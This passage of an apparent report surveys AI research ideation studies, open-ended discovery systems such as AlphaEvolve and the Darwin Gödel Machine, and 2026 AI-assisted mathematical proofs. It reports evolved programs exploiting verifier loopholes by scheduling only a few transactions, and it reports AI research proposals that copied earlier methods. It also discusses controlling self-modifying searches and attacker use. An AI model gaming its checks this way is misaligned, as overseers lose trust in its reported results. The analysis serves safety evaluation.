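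Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" of its answers. An earlier paper had described the same thing as a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each answer is connected to every other. The rest of the proposal matched that paper just as closely, and reviewers in the original experiment had not noticed the overlap.

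The program's own novelty check removed only about 1% of proposals. A language model wrote search queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and collected up to 100 results. It then compared the proposal with the ten most similar-looking results. To find out where this check failed, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 published papers. When a model received the copy and the original side by side, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When it had to find the original first, the success rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o.

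If the models were equally good at recognising a paper in both conditions, their searches found the right one in only about 58% and 77% of cases (0.513 ÷ 0.888 and 0.685 ÷ 0.890). The search was the weak step, and a query that uses a proposal's own wording tends to miss a paper that describes the same method in different words. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, failed on all 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

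Checking has improved since, though perhaps not at finding the relevant papers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a checker that ranks papers by their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application before comparing them with an idea. Its verdicts were 81% accurate on 32 expert-labelled ideas. Better ranking helps only if the search has already found the right paper.

The plagiarism study included no human proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed the same deliberate search for copying. Experts who expect to find copying may also overreport it, and in four cases researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by two points or more. The study also can't show whether the model remembered a method or worked it out again, because the experts looked only at papers from before the end of the model's training data, and the model could have seen all of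 them.

### Newer models and other fields

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. The study closest to an update is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six newer models the computer science literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. Eleven reviewers read 96 of these proposals and 96 papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals scored lower on every measure of quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap was smallest for presentation (58 against 63) and largest for expected success (50 against 71).

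This apparent reversal of the 2024 finding, when reviewers preferred the model's ideas, may partly reflect a change in the human work used for comparison. The earlier study used quick proposals, while this one used published papers, which describe work that somebody had already found worth finishing. The blinding was also poor. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the human papers, and they may have given lower scores to work they suspected was AI-generated. The six models didn't include the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. One of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored higher than the human papers for the size of its contribution, by 64 to 54, but on only 16 proposals.

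Zhong and colleagues also compared tens of thousands of proposals with the papers that researchers later published. The models often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same way of solving them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports the same pattern. When AI systems tried to reconstruct the ideas behind existing papers, they fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem and 5% of the items in every other category.

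Scoring ideas against later papers has the same flaw as using an answer key, because an idea that nobody else had counts as a failure. *HindSight* (2026), for example, gives zero to an idea that matches no later paper. Zhong and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking reviewers about the unmatched ideas separately. Human papers with no AI counterpart scored slightly higher for expected success than those with one (72 against 69), while AI proposals with no human counterpart scored lower than those with one (47 against 54). So originality seemed to lower the expected success of AI ideas but not of human ones. But these scores are predictions, and nobody carried out the proposals.

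Results from outside computer science are more evenly balanced. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all of them natural scientists, to rate how interesting they found 4,451 AI-generated ideas for joint projects. The average rating was 2.4 out of 5. The most common rating was the lowest possible, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

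Six of the leaders, all in fields related to physics, also rated ideas from PhD students without knowing the source. The students' ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and the much newer GPT-5.2's 2.58, differences well within the margin of error. The students were a weak baseline because they had ten minutes per idea and no internet. Still, nearly three years of progress in language models made surprisingly little difference to the ratings. Perhaps GPT-5.2 was no more inventive than GPT-4, or a leader's interest in a short description is too crude a measure to show an improvement.

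Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, tested a later step, writing the research plan. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects, and a researcher and three models each wrote a one-page plan. Four human reviewers gave the two kinds of plan nearly the same score, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Two AI reviewers scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. They also correctly identified the source of every plan, so they may have favored a familiar style. A developer who used one model to grade another model's ideas could get scores with the same bias.

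How people use a model can matter as much as which model they use. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 blind comparisons between AI proposals, with no human ideas included. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,100 by itself and 1,277 inside AI-Researcher, a program that made it reflect on and refine its proposals. On the usual Elo formula, experts would prefer the AI-Researcher proposals about 73% of the time. Every other such program that Chen and colleagues tried lowered the same model's score.

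### Whether models can tell which ideas will work

Someone who has 200 ideas but can test only five must choose which five. In 2024, models seemed unable to help with that choice. The best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with their reviewers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used experimental results, rather than reviewers' opinions, to judge ideas. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked language models which had done better in the experiments. Standard models did no better than guessing. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature, and it got 77% right. On 45 harder pairs, it was right about 29 times, while the majority view among five experts was right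 22 times. It also got 63.6% right on unpublished projects from the execution experiment, which it could not have seen in training.

The model's lead over people rests on a difference of seven pairs, so its size is very uncertain. Still, the experts did no better than chance at choosing between methods in their own field, which makes the low marks for expected success in the study by Zhong and colleagues look less reliable. The result also shows that a model can have the ability without showing it until somebody trains it for the task.

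Results from 2026 depend on whether researchers score a model against experts' preferences or against actual outcomes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. A model that disagrees with the experts may have worse judgement than they do, or it may be right.

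Models look better when they are judged by outcomes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI development. Participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. To reach the same performance, the best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, so where the expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor, the model needed about 17. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. Among leading models, this ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

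This supersedes the earlier conclusion that language models cannot judge research ideas, at least for problems where results come back within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and set the problems themselves, so participants did not have to find a promising question. Models may also be better at steady improvement than at spotting a breakthrough. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading models were more reliable at predicting whether a change would help or hurt than at identifying which changes would have a large effect.

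Even moderate skill at choosing which candidates to try saves effort. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) started with a program that tries out solutions to machine learning problems and added a model that picked the most promising candidates. The program then took about 15 hours to reach the performance that had previously taken 24. It is much less clear whether models can choose as well in biology, where OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests a similar ability with only 21 experiments.

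### From a novel-looking idea to a working method

In a blinded review, an expert spends about half an hour on a proposal and rates how original it looks. The rating depends partly on who the expert is. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated AI ideas that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. This supports the worry that a specialist would dismiss an unfamiliar threat as impractical. Safety testers could guard against this by using judges from several fields and by asking a separate group to search for precedents, as Gupta and Pruthi did.

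The samples suit a comparison of averages but could easily miss a rare outstanding idea. The rules of the execution experiment may also have hidden some of the ideas' value, because the researchers had to follow the method they were given, so an idea with one bad step would fail. Outside the experiment, a team would fix the step or move on to the next idea.

However, prompting is about the easiest field in which to turn an idea into a result. It needs no laboratory or materials, and little is lost when an attempt fails. Even there, each idea took an experienced researcher more than two weeks of full-time work to carry out, and the AI ideas ended with an average overall score of 3.4 out of 10. A team with a model's idea for a new biological weapon would have much more work to do, though a team with an idea for a cyberattack might not.

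## Systems built to keep discovering new things

An open-ended discovery system is a program that keeps generating solutions, testing them and building on the promising ones. In the studies of research ideas, a model proposed an idea and people then spent weeks finding out whether it worked. A discovery system automates both steps, so a model gets thousands of attempts and can use the results of earlier ones. Since 2023, such systems have produced new mathematics and faster software, but outside tests suggest that the automatic check and the way people set up the problem often matter more than the search method.

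### How the loop works

A standard test problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple solution is a five-by-five grid of circles with a radius of 0.1, plus a circle with a radius of 0.041 in one of the gaps. This scores 25 × 0.1 + 0.041 = 2.541. The best solutions that AI systems have found score about 2.636.

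A discovery system repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and writes a changed version. It usually edits a program that searches for packings, not the packing itself.
2. **Score.** A verifier runs the program, checks that every circle is inside the square and that none overlap, and adds up the radii.
3. **Store.** The system puts the program and its score in an archive.
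4. **Choose.** The system picks programs from the archive for the model to build on, some because they score well and others because they are unusual.

Rewarding difference lets a search reach solutions it would otherwise miss. Suppose that every small change to the grid lowers its score, and that an untidy layout with circles of many sizes scores only 2.48 at first (an invented figure). A search that keeps only its best program discards the untidy layout and stays at the grid's 2.541. The MAP-Elites algorithm would instead sort layouts into categories, such as how many sizes of circle they use, and keep the best in each. The untidy layout would survive as the best in its category, and after more rounds of changes it might overtake the grid. Researchers call a solution like this a stepping stone. The drawback is that the system uses some of its attempts on weak candidates, most of which never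 lead to better ones.

### What makes a search open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. It defines both terms by how well the observer can predict the outputs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E denote the expected value.

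- The outputs are novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. There is always something harder to predict further ahead.
- The outputs are learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the earlier outputs makes a given later one easier to predict.

For example, an engineer who has seen ten aircraft designs from such a system might try to predict later ones. If the engineer's prediction error would be 3 for design 20 and 5 for design 40, the designs are becoming more novel. If seeing another 20 designs cuts the error for design 40 from 5 to 2, the designs are also learnable.

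Both conditions are necessary. A television showing static is learnable but soon stops being novel, because the observer works out that every pattern is equally likely. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next. The definition therefore excludes random output, which scored well on the noun-listing test. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer, since a mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs and an alien with far better technology would find nothing new in them.

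Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed set of data is not open-ended by itself, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually stop being surprised. It could become open-ended as part of a system that checks its ideas and feeds the results back to it. Few systems meet this standard for long. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learned a huge range of tasks in a simulated world, showed fewer new abilities after about a month of training. A search for better packings also stops producing surprises once its results settle near 2.636. "Open-ended" is therefore a loose description of most of the systems below.

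### From novelty search to AlphaEvolve

In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. This can help when the goal is misleading. For example, a robot rewarded for moving closer to the exit of a maze may stay in a dead end right beside it, while one rewarded for reaching new places will eventually try another route. MAP-Elites, introduced in 2015, selects for quality as well as variety by keeping the best candidate of each kind.

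Earlier evolutionary methods changed programs using hand-written rules, which are hard to design. Language models can make sensible changes without them. In 2023, Google DeepMind used this approach in FunSearch, which found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question about large sets of points with no three in a line. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its 2023 work as the first time language models had helped discover provably correct new knowledge about an open scientific problem. FunSearch could change only one function of up to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a model.

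FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports results on more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method dating from 1969. At Google, it improved the program that assigns jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

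Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Two of the four researchers had suggested many of the original problems and advised on how to present them, so this was not an independent test. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and beating the published record on one fairly easy problem cost a few dollars in model use.

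AlphaEvolve still depended heavily on its users and always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. In one search for small sets of points with a particular geometric property, it found only sets clearly larger than the best known ones when it had no hints. When the researchers told it that a smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, it soon found much better sets and eventually matched that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and scoring rules led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

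Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was best at problems that people could have solved by finding the right combination of standard ideas, had they spent the time. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. In Boden's terms, it was good at combination and exploration but not at transformation. They were judging the models of 2025, and general models have since solved much harder problems.

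### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to the discovery system's own tools. The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement, which is impossible for most practical changes. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent looks at its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its software. Every new version that can still edit code joins the archive, and versions with high test scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen as parents.

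After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

This experiment is also good evidence for keeping an archive. The line of agents that led to the winner included two that scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line. A version that always modified its latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent made all the changes.

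The inventions were modest. They included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and choosing the best of several attempts, both of which human programmers would recognise. The researchers also kept the rules for choosing parents fixed. Some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

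### Systems that judge ideas in words

Google's AI co-scientist uses similar methods for scientific hypotheses. Separate agents propose hypotheses, rank them and review the literature. According to Novikov and colleagues, it differs from AlphaEvolve mainly because it expresses both the hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve can reject a bad suggestion by running it, which lets it continue for many rounds without building on the model's mistakes. A written hypothesis about a disease might pass many rounds of ranking and still be false.

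The AI Scientist, first published in 2024, automates machine learning research from the idea to the written paper. It is partway between the two because it can run its experiments on a computer, but no program can check whether its findings are new or important. Ten of its papers were among the 50 documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for borrowed methods. *ExpEvolve* (2026), a paper on a newer discovery system, cites a 2026 *Nature* account of The AI Scientist. Publication there suggests that scientists are interested, but it is a weaker check on any one AI-written finding than running a program or verifying a proof.

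### How much the search adds

A natural baseline for these systems is to ask the model for many separate solutions and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. They also tested a slightly more complex method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs without favouring the best ones. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source discovery system from Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI, so the team had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look weak.

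| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Separate samples | Samples building on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
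| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Separate samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the other simple method did so on six. But none of the $20 methods came close to AlphaEvolve on the sphere problem. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the table does not show which of its advantages mattered.

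How people described a problem affected the result more than the search method did. For the uncertainty inequality, a result in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper methods all lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to let the search cover a larger class of functions. On the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the first. Gideoni and colleagues call current systems "a confined form of open-endedness" because people still decide what the search can consider.

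Comparisons can also overstate a discovery system's advantage by giving it more computing. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems with separate sampling on five tasks. Each new candidate used about six times as many tokens as a separate sample, because the model had to read earlier programs first. With equal tokens, the discovery systems won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, they won by 23% to 28%. These margins are minimums, since the systems were still improving when the comparison ended and separate sampling had almost stopped improving.

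The exceptions seem to be problems that benefit from a long series of improvements. AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm took 15 successive changes, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much worse on matrix multiplication when it had to keep starting from the same initial program. Most searches build on far fewer successive changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches of 100 rounds each and found that the winning program was typically only four to six steps from the starting program. The most common change was to adjust numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

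*AgentDiscover* (2026) summarises a comparison of 30 search strategies with equal budgets, in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems. This may be partly because language models tend to repeat themselves. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a weaker model sometimes improved the results, perhaps because it produced different approaches.

### Why the verifier matters

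These results fit the idea that AI is best at inventing where ideas can be checked quickly. A search that needs 2,000 checks, run one after another, takes 33 hours if each check takes a minute on a computer. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, the search takes 38 years, or nearly two years with 20 experiments running at once.

But the successes are biased evidence for this idea, because developers chose problems whose solutions are easy to check. Novikov and colleagues explicitly left out tasks that require manual experiments. A direct test would give one system the same problem twice, first with an easy way to check solutions and then with a laborious one. None of these studies did that, but they do show what happens when automated checks are unreliable.

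Gideoni and colleagues used discovery systems and a simple sampling method to design ways for a language model to answer questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition. They tested each design only three times, so luck had a large effect on the scores. On new questions, the design that each automated method chose did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. This is because the design with the highest score is likely to have been lucky. If luck made the scores of 100 equally good designs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would seem about 7.5 points better than it is. A longer search makes this problem worse by adding more candidates.

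Verifiers can also have loopholes. Oved and colleagues asked for programs that schedule database transactions. The best program scored five times the baseline, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the verifier did not check for missing ones. After they excluded such programs, the best score was 2% above the baseline. A related study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found a program that had scheduled only one of 100 transactions. Georgiev and colleagues saw similar exploits in mathematics.

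These systems are best at inventing where checks are easy to run, accurate and hard to game. A good simulator can meet these conditions for some physical problems. AlphaEvolve improved Google's job scheduling in a simulator built on past records, and measurements in the real data centres later confirmed the gain. In much of biology, simulators are far less reliable, and a search might find designs that exploit their errors instead of real solutions. OpenAI retired its DNA-design test for a similar reason.

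### Testing a model or a whole system

A test of a model by itself could therefore miss part of what it can do with other software. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of software tasks with the simple starting agent and 59.5% with the agent that the search produced.

This gain exaggerates the problem for a careful developer, because the starting agent was deliberately basic, with only two tools, and the final one about matched the best human-designed open-source agent on SWE-bench. But it does show how much a result depends on the software around a model, which can improve after the model's release.

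The number of attempts matters too. On the Heilbronn problem, running one of the systems 40 times and keeping the best result raised its score by 19% over a single run. The 40 runs used almost 200 million tokens, an average of about five million each, while Anthropic's automated RNA-design test gave the model one million. The tasks and models differ, but an attacker with a verifier could use far more tokens than the testers did.

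Testers could probably measure most of what AlphaEvolve would add without copying it. Separate samples did nearly as well on most tasks, so testers could give the model a verifier and many attempts, then report how the score rises with the number of attempts. Problems like Heilbronn, where improvements build on one another, would need a full search like AlphaEvolve's. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench could be a good place to try this because it already scores new methods against held-out results.

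The distinction between the model and the system may also become less clear. *AgentDiscover* describes a coding agent that runs the search itself and looks up its past attempts in a database. A capable model with tools and enough time might set up its own discovery loop during an ordinary test.

Some discoveries need several AI systems. In one project by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a geometric construction, a reasoning system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Testing each system separately would not have shown what they could do together.

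A search loop probably adds the most to a model's capabilities in fields like cybersecurity, where attackers and testers can both check an idea by running it. It should add less in biology, where neither has a quick and reliable check. But if somebody built an accurate simulator of a dangerous biological process, existing models could suddenly become more capable, and developers who retest only when they release a model would miss the change.

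Many people now have access to the necessary software. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers. The open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, and it also worked well with models that anyone can download. Google could refuse a customer who wanted to use AlphaEvolve for something harmful, but people who run an open-source system on their own computers don't need a provider's permission.

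### Controlling a search that is meant to surprise

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can control a creative search productively and predictably. Restricting a search to make it safer may also prevent the unexpected results that make it useful. For example, a packing program that could use only approved layouts would be easy to control but could never discover a better layout.

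*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (Sheth et al., 2025) argues that an open-ended system carries different risks from one with a fixed task, partly because its objectives may shift as it runs. A safety test done before release could therefore become outdated. The paper calls for testing throughout the system's use, oversight by both people and software, and guidelines that change with the system.

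The transaction schedulers are a harmless example of losing control in this way. The verifier rewarded programs that skipped the work, which nobody wanted, and the search built on them. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about self-improving agents, since a flaw the benchmark misses could grow over many generations.

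One reply is that today's systems are not very open-ended, because people choose the problem, write the verifier and can stop the program. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They also note that the archive records every change, so an investigator can trace where a feature came from. These are good reasons to think present systems are manageable, although the first applies less to systems that can rewrite more of themselves.

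Hughes and colleagues also reply that if people could no longer understand a system's outputs, those outputs would stop being learnable, and the system would no longer be open-ended from their point of view. It would also be less useful, so developers have a practical reason to keep it understandable. This argument applies to a scientist who wants to learn something, but it applies much less to an attacker, who may only need something that works. An invention can also be novel, learnable and harmful at once.

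Defenders can use these systems too, and Hughes and colleagues think people will need open-ended discovery to deal with new dangers as they arise. A defender could run the same search as an attacker and fix software flaws first, but these systems would do much less to speed up a vaccine or treatment.

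## Inventions and discoveries already made by AI models

By December 2026, AI models had helped prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, found unknown flaws in well-defended software and discovered a weakness in one branch of cryptography. Like case reports in medicine, these successes show that something can happen but not how often. Each one can still show what was new, how much people contributed, and whether any published threshold or test already covered the ability.

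### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number x has a 1/ln x chance of being prime. That would give about 78,627 primes up to a million, 129 more than the true number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to any number n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

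Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Any zero off that line would allow larger errors. In October, OpenAI had published an AI-generated proof that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^24, that limit is 10^21, while the full hypothesis would give about 10^12.

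Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and its main library confirmed the next day that the code proves the standard statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports running a separate check, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors. The proof is therefore correct, and no one had found it before, but it is much harder to tell which of its ideas are new.

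*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that certain weighted sums over the primes never rise much above √x across long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would force the sums higher somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero can exist. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

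To get the estimate, Alpöge and Claude adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a related hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His argument depends on functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Working on a simplified version of the problem led the pair to try imitating this with a chain of "theta lifts", a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum up to X, so a sum over the first million numbers needs about 1,000. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

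### New ideas or known ones

Most mathematicians who have commented on the proof emphasise how much existing work it uses. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Terence Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and other fields. In March, Tao had said that such a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

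So far, there is no sign of a new type of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. Zador is not a mathematician, and the comparison fits the proof's enormous length better than it fits Claude's suggestion for the chain of theta lifts, which seems to have been a surprising idea rather than the result of a long search.

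Tao's other possibility, a new connection, remains open because hardly anyone understands the proof yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. So far, people have mainly explained the parts that were already familiar, and any new idea is probably in the rest.

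A better-documented example of a new idea came earlier, in August, when an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related question about the zeta function. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one (*No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*). Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request that Claude could not fulfil, and that it extends mathematicians' earlier ideas.

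In Boden's terms, the Riemann proof looks like combination on a huge scale, perhaps with a transformation as well. Safety testers don't need to wait for mathematicians to decide whether it includes one. Many experts knew the separate tools, but none had published a valid proof, so even a model that only combines known tools might produce something that defenders in another field don't expect.

### What Alpöge contributed

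Alpöge chose a simplified version of the problem, saw how to combine two ideas in it, and found the matching situation in the original problem. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required an expert guide.

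That is plausible, but Alpöge is the only person who has given a first-hand account of the work. A better test would be to give the same model the literature available in early October, with no human guide, and see how far it got.

Because an expert guided the model, the case is more relevant to skilled teams than to untrained attackers. A novice could not have chosen the simplified problem. But OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology partly concerns what an expert can develop with a model's help, and Alpöge's proof shows how much further an expert can get with such help, at least in mathematics.

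Hardly anyone expected a solution so soon. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each. Williams reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had put the chance that another of these problems would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. Mowshowitz notes that the forecasting site Metaculus still had 2035 as its estimate just before the announcement. Claude itself, asked about a period of 40 days, gave a probability of 0.05%.

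The companies' thresholds could not have given a warning because none of them covers mathematics. The August and October results gave only a little warning. Alpöge's timeline runs 41 days, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. A developer who judged in September that such a proof was years away would have been wrong within one cycle of testing.

### Faster Fourier transforms

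The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, computers have done this with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated methods that compute the transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson explained in another post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note on the multiplication method that many people had believed n log n was the best possible.

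On 24 November, OpenAI went further and proved that the transform needs about n√(log n) operations, and no fewer, in the standard model where a program can only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this result has a machine-checked Lean proof.

With about a million measurements (n = 2^20), log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method appears to need less than a quarter as many operations as the old one. But these formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method's constant factor were ten times the old one's, it would need fewer operations only when √(log n) was above 10, or n above 2^100 (about 10^30). No computer could store that many measurements. The result could therefore be a major discovery and still have little practical effect.

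It seems closer to Kekulé's ring than the Riemann proof does, since one of the results removed an assumption that experts had accepted. The November proof also does something that a discovery system like AlphaEvolve cannot do by running programs, because running a program measures only that program's speed, and showing that no other program is faster requires a proof.

It is hard to tell how much people contributed. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's recent mathematical papers name the company as author and list no individuals. According to Torres, most of the results OpenAI released on 6 October came from a single prompt each, which suggests that people often supplied little more than the question. But the models also relied on earlier mathematics by people. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem, in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers pointed out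 that it had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he did not think any person should get credit for the solution.

The most relevant threshold that AI companies have set is the one for AI that speeds up AI research. A faster algorithm would count toward that threshold only if it measurably sped up AI progress, and this one might not.

### Cryptography and the gap between thresholds

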